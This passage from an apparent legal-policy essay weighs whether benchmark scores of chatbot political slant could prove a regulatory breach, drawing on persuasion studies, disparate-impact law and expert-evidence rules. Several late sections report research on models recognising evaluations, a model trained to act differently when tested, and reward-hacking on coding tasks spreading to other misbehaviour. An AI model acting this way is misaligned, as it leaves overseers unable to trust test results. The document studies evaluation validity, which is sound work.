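Steering moved the models' answers close to neutral on the PCT in most languages. However, Nadeem and colleagues derived the steering direction from PCT statements and tested it on the PCT, so a model might be no more balanced when it writes an essay. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters. They scored quality automatically from features such as length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, so a fluent false answer could score well. The formula also adds to the risk of false answers because it corrects most strongly when the model is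 most certain, which may be when it is stating a well-established fact.

*Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier version of the approach. The researchers had to choose by hand how strong to make the correction and where in the model to apply it, and they warn that its effect may fade during long answers. Developers can also use these techniques to add slant. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reviews several studies in which researchers moved models toward a chosen ideology with a little extra training or a small internal change.

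Correcting a model's slant on one topic may also shift its answers on others. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when four small models were trained to give right-leaning answers on one subject, such as crime, their answers on other subjects, such as the economy, also moved right. A developer that corrected a lean on immigration could therefore create one on gender.

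Zhang and colleagues traced much of this spillover to about 4 percent of the models' neurons (small computing units), which affected political answers on every topic. They report that preventing training from changing those neurons reduced spillover by about 20 percent on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the published spillover scores fell by about a third on average, from 0.63 to 0.42. The reduction was 49 percent after training on crime but only 8 percent after training on science. A developer therefore cannot count on changing a model's answers on one topic without affecting others, and should retest those too.

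It also needs a control, because any further training can move a PCT score. The developer could train a second copy of the model on the same amount of neutral text and compare the two scores.

The accuser also has to show that the correction was available in time. Phan and colleagues published their method in May 2026, so a court could not fault a company for not using it on a model released in 2025. Even for later models, the accuser would probably need an expert to explain why a method that worked on a small open model should work on a much larger one.

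### Whether slanted answers change anyone's mind

Some legal regimes require proof of harm, and deception law requires the misleading claim to be material. Experiments on persuasion are relevant to both, but most of the clear effects come from models that researchers deliberately slanted.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss political topics and a city budget with GPT-3.5, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Participants who noticed the bias were influenced just as much.

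The neutral version scored near the centre of the PCT and declined to take a side on 76 percent of its items, yet participants from both parties became more favourable to the liberal-supported topics after talking to it. Those topics were obscure, and people may simply have liked the policies once they learned about them. But the result suggests that a model with a neutral questionnaire score can still change its users' opinions.

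Aldahoul and colleagues asked 1,523 participants to consider four policy proposals each. For each proposal, most participants talked to a model for three minutes before choosing a side. Some models were told to argue for an assigned position, while others, which had shown a lean on that topic in earlier tests, answered naturally. Telling a model to argue a side moved opinions toward that side by 10.6 percentage points more than natural conversation did. The models that answered naturally had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

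This is a problem for an accuser who has to prove harm from an unintended slant, which is the kind a no-intent rule is meant to cover. A smaller effect could still matter if millions of people used the same chatbot before a close election, and months of regular use could have a larger effect than three minutes. But neither possibility proves that anyone was harmed.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, did find substantial changes in people's views after conversations with ordinary models. They assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six leading chatbots about either policy proposals or, as a control, travel. About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. This does not contradict Aldahoul and colleagues, who counted only movement toward the side the model favoured, because people can learn something and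 change their minds in either direction.

Hewitt and colleagues also examined whether the influence was bad by comparing the changes in opinion with those in deliberative polls. In these polls, a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses an issue before answering again. Opinions tended to move in the same direction in both settings, which suggests that much of the chatbots' influence may have been healthy. However, only the deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together. The six chatbots did not differ significantly in their effects, so a regulator cannot assume that a model with a worse slant score changes opinions more.

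A deception case requires proof that the claim was likely to matter to customers, but not that anyone's political opinion changed. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT persuaded participants less if they had first been warned that it was biased against their party. This suggests that people rely on a chatbot less when told it is slanted, which would support a claim of materiality. However, ChatGPT was arguing for positions that most academic economists share, so participants who discounted its arguments were more likely to keep a misconception.

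### What employment law can and cannot lend

US employment law already lets plaintiffs use statistics to support a discrimination case without proving intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), black workers challenged a power company that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. In North Carolina at the time, 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of black men had finished high school. The company could not show that the requirements measured ability to do the work, and employees hired before it introduced them were doing the jobs well. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate.

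Congress later wrote this approach, known as disparate impact, into the statute. The worker first shows that a particular practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The employer can then justify the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. Even if it does, the worker can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Federal agencies introduced a rough screening test in 1978, the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a company hires 120 of 200 male applicants and 42 of 100 female applicants:

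- Men: 120 ÷ 200 = 60 percent
- Women: 42 ÷ 100 = 42 percent
- Ratio: 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70

The ratio is below 0.80, so the company would probably have to explain the gap. If it had hired 48 women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and it would have passed. The guidelines also allow for small numbers. If a company hires 6 of 10 men and 2 of 5 women, the ratio is 0.67, but hiring one more woman would make the rates equal.

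A duty to correct slant could borrow this sequence. The accuser would present a benchmark score, and the developer could then justify the result, for example by showing that the answers were accurate and that moving them toward the centre would make them false. The accuser could reply with a workable correction that the developer had refused to adopt. The developer would have to explain the slant because it has the training records, but the score alone would not prove a breach.

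The calculation transfers less well because hiring has countable outcomes. An applicant gets the job or doesn't, but an essay on gun control can be better or worse in many ways. A regulator also cannot compute the ratio from PCT coordinates, because zero on the compass is the middle of a scale, not the absence of what is being measured. A score of −4 therefore does not indicate twice as much slant as −2, whereas a hiring rate of 60 percent is twice a rate of 30 percent.

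Refusals are the closest equivalent to hiring decisions, but even here the size of the disparity depends on whether the regulator counts answers or refusals. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 5.5 initially answered 74.5 percent of questions from conservative users and 83.8 percent from liberal ones, a ratio of 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule. Yet it refused conservatives 57 percent more often. The regulator would have to choose which measure to use before looking at the results.

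Hiring also has a natural comparison group, the qualified people who applied or might have applied. Lawyers argue about its boundaries. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), black teachers made up 15.4 percent of the relevant labour market if it included the city of St. Louis and 5.7 percent if it did not. But both sides agreed that the right comparison was with qualified teachers nearby. People have not reached similar agreement on a reference point for political slant.

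The main federal law on employment discrimination does not protect political affiliation, so a legislature would have to create the equivalent protection for chatbot users. Disparate-impact liability is also politically disputed. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing it, but the order did not repeal the statute, so workers can still sue under it. An administration that rejects liability for unintended racial disparities would find it hard to defend the same kind of liability for unintended political ones.

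### Whether a developer can know what to do

Developers can object that a duty must be clear in advance and possible to perform. A company cannot aim at neutrality if a regulator may later choose the wording, the user and the reference point for the test. American courts take this objection seriously. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against broadcasters over brief swearing and nudity because the US broadcasting regulator, the FCC, had tightened its policy only after the programmes aired.

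The objection is persuasive against a rule that only requires neutrality, but much weaker against a duty to test and respond, which a developer can meet even if perfect neutrality is impossible. Before each release, the developer could publish its reference point, run a specified set of tests, investigate any large gap, try known corrections and record their effects.

Three hypothetical developers have models that write the weaker essay for conservatives in 11 percent of paired requests and for progressives in 4 percent. The first retrains its model, which changes the figures to 6 and 5 percent. The second tries the same method, finds that the model makes more factual errors, and publishes that result with its reasons for leaving the model as it was. The third sees the gap and does nothing. The third has breached the duty to correct slant, while the first two have arguably met it, although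 their models still favour one side.

A duty to respond still needs a threshold, because without one a developer cannot know in advance whether a 2-point gap calls for action. The regulator could publish a figure, as the employment agencies did with the four-fifths rule, and revise it for future releases. Companies may also treat the tests as paperwork and try only corrections they expect to fail. A regulator could reduce that risk by rerunning a sample of the tests and asking outside experts which corrections a competent developer would have tried.

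Such a duty would also make some breaches easier to prove. If the rule requires a test before release and the developer did not run one, the accuser does not need a benchmark score.

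## How strong the evidence must be for each use

How accurate a score must be depends on its use. A regulator can use the same score to open an inquiry, make the developer explain itself, prove a breach or check that a correction worked. The fifth premise can therefore hold for one use and fail for another.

### What a mistake costs

An inquiry can start from weak evidence, because a mistaken one usually requires the developer only to spend lawyers' time and hand over some documents. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which concerned the FTC's power to demand reports, the Supreme Court allowed agencies to investigate on suspicion, or just to assure themselves that nobody is breaking the law. PYMNTS, a trade news site, points out that the FTC has no test for telling an AI system's honest mistake from a deliberate one. The lack of a test would be a serious problem at trial, but at the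 start of an inquiry it is a reason to ask for the developer's records.

Inquiries into speech can still do harm. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. A regulator could use a benchmark to help avoid that suspicion. If it tests every large chatbot the same way and questions the developers with the worst results, it can show that it did not choose its targets by their politics.

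Requiring a developer to explain a score takes more work, since engineers may have to trace where the slant came from. The score should therefore be repeatable, and the developer should know in advance what score will trigger the requirement. But even if the regulator wrongly suspects a breach in about half of these cases, it does little injustice as long as a good explanation ends the matter.

A regulator might wrongly treat an unconvincing explanation for a bad score as proof of breach. Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence guards against a similar problem in civil trials. A presumption usually requires the opposing party to produce evidence, but it does not shift the burden of persuasion. A rule on slant could work the same way, requiring the accused party to respond to a bad score while the accuser still has to prove the breach.

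A finding of breach can bring a fine or end a contract, so it needs better evidence. Under the ordinary civil standard, the accuser must show that the claim is more likely true than not. This standard is called the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, the preponderance of the evidence. Since *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), it has also been the default in formal federal agency hearings, even when the penalty is severe.

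Some American civil cases require clear and convincing evidence, which means that the claim must be highly probable. Courts have not fixed a percentage, though lawyers often illustrate the standard with a probability of about 75 percent. A public figure who sues for libel, for example, must meet this standard when proving that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Courts require such strong evidence to protect speech, so a developer could argue for the same standard in a case about a chatbot's political answers.

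When a regulator checks a correction, missing a slant that remains is worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm means extra work for the developer, but missing a slant closes the case while users still get slanted answers. The developer should therefore have to show that the remaining gap is small. If the rule allows a gap of 2 points and a test measures 1 point with a margin of error of 3, the true gap could be as large as 4 points, so the developer hasn't shown that the correction worked.

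### How far to trust a flag

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on false alarms. Suppose 30 of 100 models are in breach, and a test flags 90 percent of those, or 27. It also wrongly flags 20 percent of the other 70, or 14. Of the 41 flagged models, 27 are in breach, so a flagged model is in breach with a probability of about 66 percent. If the false-alarm rate is 40 percent, the test wrongly flags 28 models, and the probability falls to 27 ÷ 55, or about 49 percent. The general formula is:

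P(breach | flag) = p × c ÷ [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

p is the share of all models that are in breach, c is the share of models in breach that the test detects, and f is the false-alarm rate. In the table, c is always 90 percent.

| False-alarm rate | Flagged model in breach, if 30% of models are | Flagged model in breach, if 10% of models are |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 50% |
| 20% | 66% | 33% |
| 40% | 49% | 20% |

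If 30 percent of models are in breach, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 13 percent for a flagged model to have a 75 percent chance of being in breach. The same test becomes less convincing as the industry improves, because a smaller share of the models it flags are in breach.

The test is much better as a screen. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, it leaves 59 models unflagged, and only 3 of them are in breach. A regulator with a small staff could reasonably start with the 41 flagged models and leave the rest for later.

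Even 66 percent might not be enough to prove a breach. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a woman said that a bus had forced her car off the road, but she couldn't identify the bus. The defendant ran the only licensed bus line on that street, yet the highest court in Massachusetts refused to let a jury find against the company on the odds alone. The calculation here has a similar weakness. The 30 percent describes other companies' models, so a developer could fairly object that the case against it rests partly on its competitors' conduct.

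An accuser might try to strengthen the case by running the test again and counting only models flagged both times. If the mistakes on the two runs are unrelated, both runs flag 81 percent of the models in breach and 4 percent of the others, and the probability that a flagged model is in breach rises to about 90 percent. But if the wrong flags come from the test itself, for instance because it forces a choice, the same 14 models would fail again, and the probability would stay at 66 percent however often the accuser repeated the test.

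The same limit applies to an averaged score:

average squared error = b² + σ² ÷ n

Here b is the error that every run shares, σ is the standard deviation of the errors that differ between runs, and n is the number of independent runs. If b is 1 point and σ is 1.5, the typical error is about 1.8 points after one run and 1.0 after 300. More runs won't reduce it below b. Only a different instrument, with another format and another grader, has a chance of revealing b.

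### Whether a court would admit the score

In an American federal trial, an expert would normally present the score, and the developer could ask the judge to exclude the testimony. Under Rule 702, the judge must then decide whether the expert's method is more likely than not reliable, and whether the expert has applied it reliably to the facts. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in a reference manual for judges, traces this duty to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether an anti-nausea drug caused birth defects. The Supreme Court listed five factors for judges to consider, none of them decisive:

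- whether anyone has tested the method, or could
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

Forced-choice scores and graded written answers are both readily testable. Other researchers can rerun the PCT with new wordings, and Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions. An expert can also calculate PCT coordinates with the weights that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed.

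The error rate is a much bigger problem. Debevc and colleagues calculate that uniform guessing produces a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a model that ignored the questions would score below the illustrative limit of −3 on about 6 percent of single runs. Averaging hundreds of runs removes that kind of error. But the court would need to know how often the test flags a model that is not slanted in the rule's sense. Nobody knows that rate, because there is no set of models whose slant has been established independently of the test.

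Graded answers have the same gap, and graders also make mistakes. Published margins of error may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations understate standard errors by 40 to 60 percent. If so, a reported margin of ±2 points should be between ±3.3 and ±5.

Kaplan's method suggests a partial solution. He trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful, so he knew how strong a push each version had received. A tester could do the same with partisan text to find how strong a push the test can detect. This would show how often the test catches that kind of slant, but the tester would still need an agreed reference point to decide which models should pass.

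Peer review helps the developer at least as much as the accuser. Röttger and colleagues' critique of the Political Compass Test appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests on their own websites. When *Daubert* returned to the appeals court, the judges also considered whether experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit. On this point, a benchmark published before the dispute would carry more weight than one the accuser commissioned for it.

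Controlling standards hardly exist yet. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". NIST invited comments until March 2026 on a draft guide that companies could adopt voluntarily. The PCT has at least stayed almost unchanged since 2001, according to Debevc and colleagues, but some of its issues have lost their political meaning and newer ones are missing. Each benchmark designer chooses the criteria for judging written answers.

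Scientists accept both kinds of test for comparing models on a fixed set of questions. They agree much less on whether a questionnaire shows what ordinary users receive, which could matter more to a court. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts blamed a man's lung cancer on industrial chemicals, partly because infant mice exposed to them had developed a different cancer. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of their testimony because of the "analytical gap" between the studies and the conclusion. An expert who infers from a model's PCT answers that it writes slanted essays leaves a similar gap, though grading its essays directly would narrow it.

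Judges may also ask whether an expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations, such as the test's wording or the apparent politics of the asker. Since a 2023 amendment to Rule 702, they must check that the expert doesn't overstate the result. An expert might be allowed to say that the model wrote the weaker letter for conservatives in 11 percent of the tested pairs, but not that the model is biased against conservatives.

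AI graders raise a further question because nobody can cross-examine them. Shelton (2025), a retired judge, reproduces a proposed Rule 707, which would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements. The judiciary's evidence committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to advance the proposal, according to *How Attys Can Use AI To Surface Narratives In E-Discovery* (Jones, 2025). The rule would stop an accuser from submitting a model's grades as neutral fact without showing that they are reliable.

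The side that uses an AI grader may also have to explain how that grader works. According to Holland & Knight's *What the New Reference Manual for Scientific Evidence Teaches Us About AI* (2026), disputes over admissibility will likely depend partly on access to algorithms and training data. An accuser who uses a commercial model as the grader probably can't provide access to either.

Opinion surveys are a more encouraging precedent, because courts once doubted them but now accept them in many kinds of case, including deceptive advertising. Diamond, Kugler and Druckman (2025), in *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, advise the party offering a survey to describe the population, the sampling method, the response rate, whether respondents were attentive and honest, and possible sources of bias. For a benchmark, the population would be the requests that users send, and the response rate would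 be the share of answers that the tester could score. A check on attentiveness would show whether the model responded to the content of the question or just picked the first option.

On these criteria, a judge would probably admit a careful test of written answers as evidence of a narrow claim and could well exclude a single run of the PCT. Rule 702 binds federal courts, but agencies follow looser rules in their own hearings. An official who only asks a vendor to explain a score does not have to satisfy Rule 702.

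### Measuring a change instead of a position

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by testing the same model before and after a correction. A bathroom scale that reads 2 kilograms too heavy still shows correctly that a man has lost 5. In the same way, if a test adds a constant error b to a model's true position T, the error disappears from the difference:

(T_after + b) − (T_before + b) = T_after − T_before

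Kaplan defends AI graders on the ground that a grader's biases cancel if they affect answers from before and after a change to the model equally, unless the grader misses the whole change. He also recommends a null test, in which the tester compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and any larger difference shows how much apparent change is noise.

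A before-and-after comparison shows how far the model moved, but not whether it moved toward neutrality. Suppose a score changes from −3 (left-leaning) to 0 (neutral). If the test scores models 3 points too far left, the model was neutral before the correction and now leans right. The regulator still needs an agreed reference point, although this matters less when several different tests place the model's starting position on the same side of neutral.

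Training a model to do well on the test can make the comparison useless. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also began misbehaving in other ways. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat evaluations, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. Similarly, a developer that trains a model on neutral answers to survey questions could produce one that is neutral only on surveys. This does not always happen, since Phan and colleagues' training also improved scores on Anthropic's test.

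Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use and asked which were which. They measured recognition by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. Political questionnaires are probably easy to spot, since the models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested usually guessed that a researcher or pollster was asking.

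Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they act differently when they do. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Kaplan cites a 2025 study in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and a 2026 study that found little change in reasoning models that said they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. If a model behaves a little better on every test, both before and after the correction, the effect could cancel out when the scores are compared, but not if the correction itself taught the model to be neutral only when a question looks like a test.

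A change in settings can also hide a slant. One of Kaplan's two models could reason step by step before it answered. With reasoning on, its answers barely changed until harmful advice made up 90 percent of its training data, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan's two models were small and his questions weren't political, but checking a second setting takes little extra work. If a product offers both settings, a tester should check the correction in both.

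The company may also replace the model without changing its name. In another 2026 study that Kaplan cites, researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An outsider who finds less slant in December than in October may therefore be comparing two different models. The developer can prevent this by recording exact versions and keeping the old version available for retesting.

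A developer can make a model look less slanted by reporting results selectively, without changing the model. Suppose scores vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a developer tries 20 wordings after its "correction" but publishes only the best result. The best of 20 independent scores is on average about 2.8 points better than the mean, so an unchanged model with a mean score of −4 could appear to have moved to about −1. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar practice outside politics, in which Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, before it released Llama 4.

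### A protocol that would meet most of the objections

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a chatbot gives supporters of both main American parties equally good help with letters to Congress. A defensible test could work like this:

1. The regulator states the task and the reference point, which here is equal quality of help for opposing requests on the same issue.
2. It draws wordings from real requests and varies the asker, with no stated politics, left-leaning and right-leaning, in known proportions. It reports each group separately.
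3. It lets the model decline, stay neutral or argue both sides, and counts those answers for each party instead of discarding them.
4. At least two graders from companies not under test score the letters without knowing which model wrote them. Democrats and Republicans label a sample to check the graders for political bias.
5. An outside body keeps some of the requests secret until the test.
6. The regulator reports an interval with every result and gives results by issue as well as overall.
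7. Before the first run, it publishes the limit, the number of runs, the model versions and the rules for excluding answers. Afterwards it publishes every run.

Results for each issue matter because an average across issues can hide a change on one of them. In Kaplan's experiments, harmful training clearly shifted particular kinds of behaviour in ways that a single overall score would not have shown.

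The interval has to account for the correlation between rewordings of the same request. Suppose a test contains 30 pairs of requests, each in six wordings, and the model fails 11 percent of the 180 results. If the results were independent, the margin of error would be about ±4.6 points. But a model that fails a pair in one wording will often fail it in another. The standard correction divides the number of results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 180 results provide only as much information as about 51 independent ones, and the margin grows to ±8.6 points. If the limit is a failure rate of 5 percent, the first margin would support a finding that the model exceeds it, but the second would not.

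Published standards cover parts of this protocol. In its report AI 800-3, NIST recommends statistical models that estimate how a system would perform on the wider set of questions from which a benchmark draws its items, and that separate the difficulty of the questions from the differences between systems. NIST tried these methods on 22 leading AI models, but with three benchmarks of ability, not political slant. It has also begun testing AI models on data they have not seen, starting with systems that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

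The standards do not address the legal question. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI-testing bodies, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. A tester could follow such guidance perfectly and still have no basis for calling a 5-point gap a breach.

### What the protocol would cost, and why it might still fall short

The computing would be affordable. With 200 pairs of requests, five wordings, three kinds of asker and four repetitions, the chatbot would write 24,000 letters, which other models could grade. Human labelling would cost more. It would take 200 hours if two people each spent six minutes on each of 1,000 pairs, and the regulator would have to recruit labellers from both parties. The regulator would also need new secret requests for every round, because a developer can read any request sent to its own servers.

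Secrecy also makes the test harder to challenge. A developer accused of breach will want to see the requests its model failed, and a court would probably require the regulator to show them. The regulator could disclose them after the test and then stop using them, but the developer would learn what kinds of request to expect next time.

A critic could accept all seven steps and still reject the result as proof of breach. The regulator chose the task and the limit, and its leaders may owe their jobs to one of the two parties. If the regulator decides that both sides deserve equally good letters on whether the 2020 election was stolen, the test will penalise a model for accuracy. Careful sampling also cannot rule out that a model recognises even realistic requests as a test. Even a wide gap would not prove the fourth premise, which concerns the developer's conduct.

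A legislature could avoid some of these arguments by defining breach as failing a named test by more than, for example, 5 points. An accurate score would then prove the breach. American states did something similar with drink-driving when they banned driving above a set blood alcohol level, so prosecutors no longer had to prove impairment. But the alcohol limit rests on decades of evidence about crashes, and nobody has comparable evidence linking a slant score to harm. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train for the named test, which would make a passing score less and less informative about the answers users receive.
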